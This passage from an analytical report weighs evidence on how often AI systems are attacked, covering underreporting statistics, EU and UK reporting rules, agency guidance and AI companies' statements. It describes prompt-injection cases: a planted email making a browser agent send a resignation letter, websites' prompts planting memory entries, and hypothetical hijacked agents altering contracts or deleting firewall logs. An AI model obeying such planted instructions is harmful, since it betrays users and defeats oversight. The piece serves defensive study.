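The number of publicly reported attacks can double even if the number of attacks stays the same. If N is the number of attacks, d the share that victims detect, and p the share of detected attacks that become public, the expected number of public reports is R = Ndp. Estimating N from R requires dividing by dp, but nobody knows d or p for attacks on AI. If d were between 10 and 40 percent and p between 2 and 10 percent, ten reports could mean anywhere from 250 to 5,000 attacks.

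A record can also include events that weren't attacks while missing real ones. Suppose the first year's list also contains 15 demonstrations by researchers that people mistake for attacks. Only 10 of its 25 entries are then attacks, and it still misses 990 of the 1,000 that happened. Removing the demonstrations would make the list more accurate but wouldn't help find the missing attacks.

Even a perfect count would give only a total. The rate also depends on exposure, meaning how many opportunities attackers had. If r is the number of attacks per unit of use and E is the amount of use, then N = rE and the expected number of reports becomes:

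R = r × E × d × p

Suppose public reports of attacks rise from 10 to 60 in a few years. Over the same period, AI use triples, the share of attacks detected rises from 20 to 30 percent, and the share of detected attacks made public rises from 5 to 10 percent. These changes alone would multiply reports by 3 × 1.5 × 2 = 9, to 90. With only 60 reports, the rate of attacks per unit of use must have fallen by a third, even though the number of attacks doubled from 1,000 to 2,000.

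The right measure of exposure depends on the attack. For indirect prompt injection, it might be the number of emails and web pages from strangers that agents read. For stolen API keys, the number of active keys would be a better measure. The number of companies that "use AI" is easy to get from surveys, but it doesn't change when a company that already had one chatbot adds 500 agents with access to its files.

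Public-health agencies also have to estimate the number of cases from late and incomplete reports. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at a US government workshop in May 2026, McGregor (2026) called for similar "nowcasting" measures for AI incidents, which estimate the current number of cases by correcting for the usual reporting delay. Nowcasting could help with the five to seven months that real incidents took to reach ATLAS. But it can't correct for attacks that nobody detects unless another source, such as a careful audit of a random sample of systems, shows how many there are.

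### Reporting duties and sharing schemes

Article 73 of the EU AI Act could produce more reports, but it covers few of the attacks described here. From 2 August 2026, it requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. But amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The reporting duty may therefore produce little data before those dates.

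Pustozerova and colleagues point out a more lasting gap in Article 73, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report an attack only if it causes serious harm. A provider need not report a takeover that someone stops in time, or a flaw like EchoLeak that no one has used to cause such harm. Regulators would thus learn about some of the worst attacks but not about near misses, which are probably more common and could help other companies prepare.

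The Act also requires companies to keep logs for high-risk systems for at least six months. That will help investigators, but the rules do not explicitly require the logs to cover an agent's tool calls, changes to its memory, or the tasks it delegates. Six months may also be too short if an attacker plants an instruction in an agent's memory and the agent acts on it much later.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025, goes into more detail. Under Commitment 9, providers that follow the code report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office when they involve the most powerful general-purpose models, those that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Providers also have to keep some information from the start, because they can't always reconstruct an incident afterwards. But the code is voluntary and applies to a small number of model providers, not to every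 company that builds an agent on their models. The reports won't improve public statistics unless the AI Office publishes totals.

MITRE set up its AI Incident Sharing initiative to address a different problem, companies' fear of embarrassment. MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) describes the initiative as a "safe space" where trusted contributors share anonymised data on real incidents. It resembles the exchanges that the 2022 workshop asked for. The website opened in September 2024. A company that submits an incident can join the group that receives the data, according to IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative* (2024).

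This exchange gives companies a reason to report incidents, but it may do little for those that have not detected any. MITRE does not appear to have published how many incidents members have submitted, so outsiders can't tell whether the scheme has uncovered many hidden attacks or very few. The scheme also covers AI systems in general, which Pustozerova and colleagues consider too limited for incidents involving agents.

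Aviation has a more developed reporting system, and MITRE already runs a safety-data exchange for that industry. EU aviation law combines compulsory and voluntary reporting, requires authorities to remove identifying details, and protects people who report honest mistakes from punishment. Aviation authorities also know how many flights take off, so they can calculate accidents per flight. A similar scheme for AI would need companies, including those that saw no attacks that year, to report how many agents they run and roughly how many tasks those agents perform.

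## How do AI companies, governments and expert panels judge the threat now?

By 2026, AI companies and Western security agencies broadly agreed that prompt injection is a lasting weakness, but few had quantified how often attackers exploit it. Their statements are easy to misread because some are reports that attackers are exploiting AI systems, some are predictions that they will, and some are only warnings that they could.

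### The British assessment to 2027

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, can draw on classified intelligence as well as public and industry sources. Its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published on 7 May 2025, gives its probability words fixed meanings. "Almost certain" means at least 95 percent, "highly likely" means 80 to 90 percent, and "unlikely" means 25 to 35 percent.

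The NCSC judged that hackers were almost certainly already using AI to research victims, write convincing messages and look for software flaws. It wrote about attacks on AI systems in the future tense, saying that threat actors "will almost certainly exploit this additional threat vector" as organisations connect AI to their data and equipment. It also said that prompt injection, software flaws and supply-chain attacks could already let an intruder use an AI system to reach whatever it connects to. It didn't say how many attacks on AI systems had happened or name any specific case.

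A forecast like this can be almost certain even if attacks are rare. Suppose British organisations run 10,000 connected AI systems, and each has an independent 0.03 percent chance of being exploited by 2027. The chance that attackers exploit at least one is 1 − 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 95 percent, although on average they would exploit only three. Attackers had exploited the agent-building tool Langflow by the month the NCSC published its forecast, and nine months later someone used a stolen key to tamper with the coding assistant Cline.

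In the same document, the NCSC made a riskier forecast about attacks by AI. It thought fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled people would need to stay involved. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without a human hacker directing them. This suggests that secret intelligence is of limited help in predicting what AI will do in two years. Still, one such event doesn't refute a forecast that allowed a 25 to 35 percent chance, and the NCSC had warned that "technical surprise is likely".

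### Why the NCSC doubts that prompt injection can be fixed

The NCSC's most detailed view of prompt injection comes from David C, one of its technical directors. His blog post of 8 December 2025, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on websites.

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A badly written website might build a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types in the "name" box. If the visitor types part of a command instead of a name, the database might run it and return everyone's records. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

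David C argues that language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data. The designer's instructions and a stranger's email reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model only predicts the next token. Developers can train it to prioritize certain instructions or mark which text is data, but he describes this as adding a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection.

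David C therefore advises limiting the damage. Security specialists call a program a "confused deputy" when someone with fewer privileges tricks it into misusing its own. He calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and tells designers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use. He recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion, that a model's privileges should drop to the level of whoever wrote the text it is reading. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could. He also advises companies to log failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries, and to distrust any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

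David C's post contains much less about how often attacks happen. He writes that prompt injection attacks are "regularly reported" in systems that use generative AI, but doesn't say whether the reports come from victims or from researchers, who carried out most of the well-known successful attacks at the time. He warns that if developers build AI into most applications without designing for prompt injection, "a similar wave of breaches may follow".

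According to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025), the NCSC said two years earlier that prompt injection might turn out to be the "SQL injection of the future". Its view of how fixable the problem is has since changed. David C gives no date for the possible wave, but in his history, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, about 12 years after they were first described. As a rough comparison, the same delay would put a peak for prompt injection, which got its name in 2022, in the mid-2030s. The peak could come much sooner, because companies may connect agents to their systems faster than they once connected websites to databases.

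### Agencies outside Britain

In May 2026, six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States (CISA and the NSA) published joint guidance on AI agents, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

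The guidance illustrates the risks with invented scenarios. In one, a company gives a procurement agent wide access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only when it installs the agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's privileges, and then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because the trusted agent performs each action. In another, an insider asks an agent that installs security updates to also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the evidence.

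These scenarios are hypothetical but plausible, and the researchers who found EchoLeak showed that something comparable was possible in a real product. The agencies acknowledge that intelligence about threats to agents is "still evolving" and that industry reports focus more on people misusing AI platforms than on threats specific to agents. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) still wrote that agents' autonomy, tools and privileges "can create opportunities" for prompt injection and other attacks.

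American agencies have been much more definite about model copying. The NSA, CISA and FBI named the companies they accused of it. This may be because the evidence is easier to find, since AI companies can see suspicious accounts in their own records, whereas a hijacked agent may leave nothing unusual for its owner to notice.

The US standards institute, NIST, says many agents are currently vulnerable to hijacking, based on tests by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). This finding doesn't show how often agents are attacked. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), issued by CAISI in January, asked companies, researchers and the public for evidence about the security of agents.

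*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new security threats and that worry about security is holding back their adoption. Respondents also thought that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. The responses are good evidence of what people in the field believe, but they can't show how common attacks are, since people who answer a government request about agent security mostly work on the problem or sell something related to it.

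The respondents disagreed about which threat matters most. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for logging in to online services, told NIST that the most pressing threat was "not a novel technical exploit" but people sharing their own passwords and keys with agents, which its members had seen across several industries. Sharing a password is not an attack, and the foundation has an interest in promoting better login standards, but this was one of the few claims about agents that came from observing ordinary companies. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, said that the risks it described were "not speculative concerns" and that it had analysed real incidents involving agents.

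Two prominent international reports give little evidence of how often AI systems are attacked. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, wrote in its October 2025 annual threat report that AI-supported phishing reportedly made up more than 80 percent of observed social engineering by early 2025. These attacks use AI against people, so the figure can't be used to estimate attacks on AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is more relevant. It concluded that getting harmful output from models had become harder, but that users could still sometimes do it by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. This conclusion is about whether jailbreaks work and doesn't show how many people try them.

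### What the AI companies say about their own products

The large AI companies have been unusually frank about prompt injection. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams on the web. OpenAI had trained an automated attacker to find weaknesses in its browser agent. In one laboratory test, a planted email got the agent to send the user's boss a resignation letter when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. The test shows what could have happened to a customer. OpenAI then strengthened the agent against such attacks.

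A month earlier, Anthropic had reported that about 1 percent of test attacks succeeded against its Claude Opus 4.5 model when it worked in a browser with new safeguards. The attacker was adaptive, meaning it changed its approach when an attack failed. Anthropic said this was still a meaningful risk and that no browser agent was immune. In its reply to NIST, Anthropic listed prompt injection, tampering with an agent's memory and malicious tools among the threats it studies.

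Google agrees that prompt injection can't simply be solved. It judges from its searches of the web that attempts are happening, that few are dangerous yet, and that the problem will get worse.

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that ordinary businesses were trying to manipulate AI assistants to promote themselves. Their websites had "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened the visitor's AI assistant with a prepared prompt, which asked for a summary and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. These count as attempted attacks under the definition used here because users had not agreed to have their assistants' memory altered, though many of the marketing staff involved probably didn't see them that way.

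The companies' admission that they can't solve prompt injection is fairly credible because it could put off customers. It is also convenient for them, since a company that has warned everyone may find it easier to share the blame when something goes wrong. The companies base their statements on tests and examples of attempted attacks. They don't report how many customers had agents that followed an attacker's instructions, a number that only the companies might be able to supply.

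Even with the records, the companies would have to decide what counts as an incident. Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing federal definitions of a security incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm, according to a summary of the replies by the Technology Policy Institute (2026), a think tank. A company normally looks for someone who got in without permission. If a planted instruction causes a payment agent to pay a thief, the agent uses its own valid login, so by some definitions there was no intrusion. Other respondents asked for a CVE-like database of AI flaws, and Google asked for standard tests designed for agents.

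Researchers from Princeton University argued in the same consultation that critical infrastructure needs agents that are reliable 99.9 to 99.999 percent of the time, well above current levels. That range means between one failure in 1,000 tasks and one in 100,000. Such a figure would be useful for judging the risk of accidents but less informative about attacks. An agent that fails on only one kind of request in 100,000 would rarely fail with ordinary users, but an attacker who found that request could send it every time.

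### The *AI Security Priorities* workshop

The closest recent counterpart to the 2022 workshop is a project led by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, and the research organisation RAND. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), published in July, presents the results. The team interviewed more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, refined the findings at a workshop, and ranked areas of work by importance and by cost-effectiveness.

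| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A national strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | A public hub of security tools and guidance |
| 2 | Sharing information about threats and incidents | Specifications for top-tier security testing |
| 3 | Rules for what AI agents may access | Plans for responding to incidents |
| 4 | Hardware that protects models while they run | Managing the risks of AI agents |
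| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | Studying how an AI could attack its own host |
| 6 | Public-private partnerships | Sharing information about threats and incidents |

The top item on the importance list is for the government to discourage other countries from stealing or sabotaging the most valuable models, which is a different worry from a shop's chatbot handing out refunds. This item is not among the top six for cost-effectiveness. Sharing information about incidents is on both lists, at second and sixth, four years after people at the 2022 workshop asked for much the same thing. Its high ranking suggests that people with good access to the industry still felt poorly informed about attacks.

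Gekker and colleagues disclose substantial conflicts of interest. Irregular sells security testing and auditing to AI companies and governments, and it may profit if readers adopt the recommendations. The second item on the cost-effectiveness list closely matches Irregular's business, and auditing AI companies ranks seventh for importance. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Two of its founders, who both own shares in it, are among the authors. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring agents, although he worked on the paper while at RAND.

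RAND told the paper's independent reviewers about these conflicts and asked them to look for signs that the method favoured the companies. That is a serious precaution, but it can't remove a bias in who took part, because people who work on AI security are likely to think it deserves more money even if they own no shares.

The paper's headline findings do not include an estimate of how often attacks happen. The paper says poisoning and theft are becoming more likely because advanced AI systems are becoming more valuable targets. Participants ranked remedies, so the rankings don't show how common they think attacks are. A participant could put deterrence first because she thinks states are stealing models every month, or because she thinks one theft in ten years would be a disaster. The rankings also cover problems other than attacks on AI, such as insecure code written by AI.

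### Forecasts and whether they came true

Most forecasts about attacks on AI cannot be checked because they lack a date or an amount. For example, in Dark Reading's *Expect an Increase in Attacks on AI Systems* (undated, but apparently from 2021), Eugene Neelou, co-founder of the AI security firm Adversa, said it was "only a question of time" before attacks on real AI systems became as common as spam or ransomware. He acknowledged that they were not yet numerous.

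Neelou's two comparisons differ greatly in scale. Spammers send billions of messages a day, while known ransomware victims number in the thousands each year. He presumably meant attacks other than spam, since much spam is already an attempt to get past an AI filter and counting it would have made his forecast true when he made it. The public record shows nothing like that number of confirmed compromises from other attacks.

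Adversa's evidence was a count of research papers, which measures academic interest rather than real-world attacks. Dark Reading reports that more than 1,500 papers on AI security appeared on one scientific site in 2019, compared with 56 in 2016, a 27-fold rise. Of the papers on attacks, 65 percent were about computer vision, whereas the best-known attacks since then have been on language models.

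| Forecast | Made | Due | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner: about 30 percent of cyberattacks will use poisoned data, stolen models or adversarial examples | 2020 | 2022 | Wrong, on all public evidence |
| Lohn: attacks are likely to become common | 2020 | No date | Depends on the meaning of "common" |
| Neelou: as common as spam or ransomware | About 2021 | No date | Not met, unless spam itself counts |
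| The 2022 workshop: attacks will become more frequent | 2022 | No date | More known cases, but no reliable rate |
| Gartner: a quarter of company breaches will trace back to abuse of AI agents | 2024 | 2028 | Open |
| NCSC: attackers will almost certainly exploit AI systems as a way in | May 2025 | 2027 | Already true |
| David C: a wave of breaches may follow | December 2025 | No date | Open, and conditional |

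Gartner's first forecast is the only one in the table whose deadline has passed, and Apruzzese and colleagues found that it was badly wrong. Gartner's second forecast may be hard to check even in 2028, because "abuse" of agents could include an employee misusing one, and investigators would have to know that an agent was involved. The NCSC's forecast came true because it predicted so little. This record gives no reason to trust any particular number for the coming years, and a slight reason to distrust large ones.

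### Do few reports mean few attacks?

There are two reasons to take the low number of documented incidents at face value. First, searches by Google and by Khodayari and colleagues covered billions of web pages and found few instructions that a serious thief might have written. Second, victims tend to notice missing money, so if criminals were regularly emptying accounts through hijacked agents, banks would be receiving complaints and newspapers would have reported at least some of the cases.

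The counterargument is that most organisations are not looking for attacks. The *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (NCSC-IE, 2026), from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, draws on a survey and interviews of Irish public bodies. Few had any monitoring designed for AI, and they had trouble finding staff who could manage its security risks. Larger companies may not be much better prepared. In a talk summarised by NIST (2026), Robert Saul, who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, said organisations are deploying AI faster than they update their incident response plans.

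A lack of reported attacks is more reassuring when attacks are more likely to be detected. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 50 percent chance that attackers hijacked one of her AI agents last year. If her monitoring catches 80 percent of hijackings, a year without an alarm lowers that chance to 17 percent. If it catches 5 percent, the chance falls only to 49 percent.

These arguments apply to different attacks. The lack of reports is decent evidence that open theft of money is rare, but very weak evidence that quiet leaks are.

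### Do agents give attackers more reason to try?

Several assessors think AI systems become more attractive targets when they work as agents, because agents can do more. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told NIST that an agent with access to email or bank accounts could do far more damage if someone gave it bad instructions. Its *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) traces the principle behind such attacks to "reflexive control", a Soviet idea of tricking an opponent into acting against his own interests while he believes he is serving them. Criminals don't need to know the theory to exploit an agent that can send payments.

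The opposing argument is that agents also make the old methods more profitable. The OpenID Foundation says employees share their passwords with agents. If so, a thief who steals one of those passwords can reach everything the agent could, without needing a model to obey him. Pustozerova and colleagues also think attackers mostly prefer the old methods, but they rely on studies from 2023 and 2024, before agents were widely used.

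Agents probably do increase the number of people who want to attack AI systems, but that doesn't mean most of them will use prompt injection. If companies follow the government's joint guidance and give agents only low-risk tasks, attackers will have little to steal, and forecasts of a wave of breaches will be wrong partly because people believed them.

### Should spending follow observed harm or possible harm?

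Pustozerova and colleagues want companies to prepare for attacks on agents even while such attacks are rare. The history of SQL injection supports this. By David C's account, better defaults became normal only after a decade of compromises and leaks, and website owners who waited for evidence of harm were often harmed themselves. Waiting also makes the problem harder to fix, since it is easier to limit an agent's permissions before a company's daily work depends on them.

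The argument for prioritizing attacks that have already caused harm is that no budget can cover every possible attack. CISA keeps its catalogue of exploited flaws for this reason, so that administrators can deal with those first. A hospital that pays for protection against an attack nobody has carried out has less to spend on protection against ransomware, which regularly shuts hospitals down. Many of those who warn about possible harm also sell protection against it.

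A company could try to decide which threat to address first by comparing expected losses. In an invented example, ordinary phishing has a 20 percent chance each year of costing the company $100,000, for an expected loss of $20,000. The company could lose $10 million if someone hijacked its payment agent. If the chance of that is 0.05 percent a year, the expected loss is $5,000, and phishing should come first. If the chance is 0.5 percent, the expected loss is $50,000, and the agent should come first. A real company would face the same difficulty, because nobody can say which estimate is closer to the truth.

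Some precautions are worthwhile either way. If the company's bank caps the agent's total payments at $50,000 a year, the expected loss falls to between $25 and $250. The cap costs little and works even if the model follows every instruction it reads, which is why David C prefers safeguards outside the model. The disagreement matters more for expensive measures such as special hardware to protect models, which ranked fourth for importance in *AI Security Priorities*. A company that trains a frontier model may have good reason to buy such hardware before anyone has stolen a frontier model, because it could not get its own back after a theft. That reason doesn't apply to a company that rents the same model to answer customers' questions, because it doesn't hold the model's parameters.
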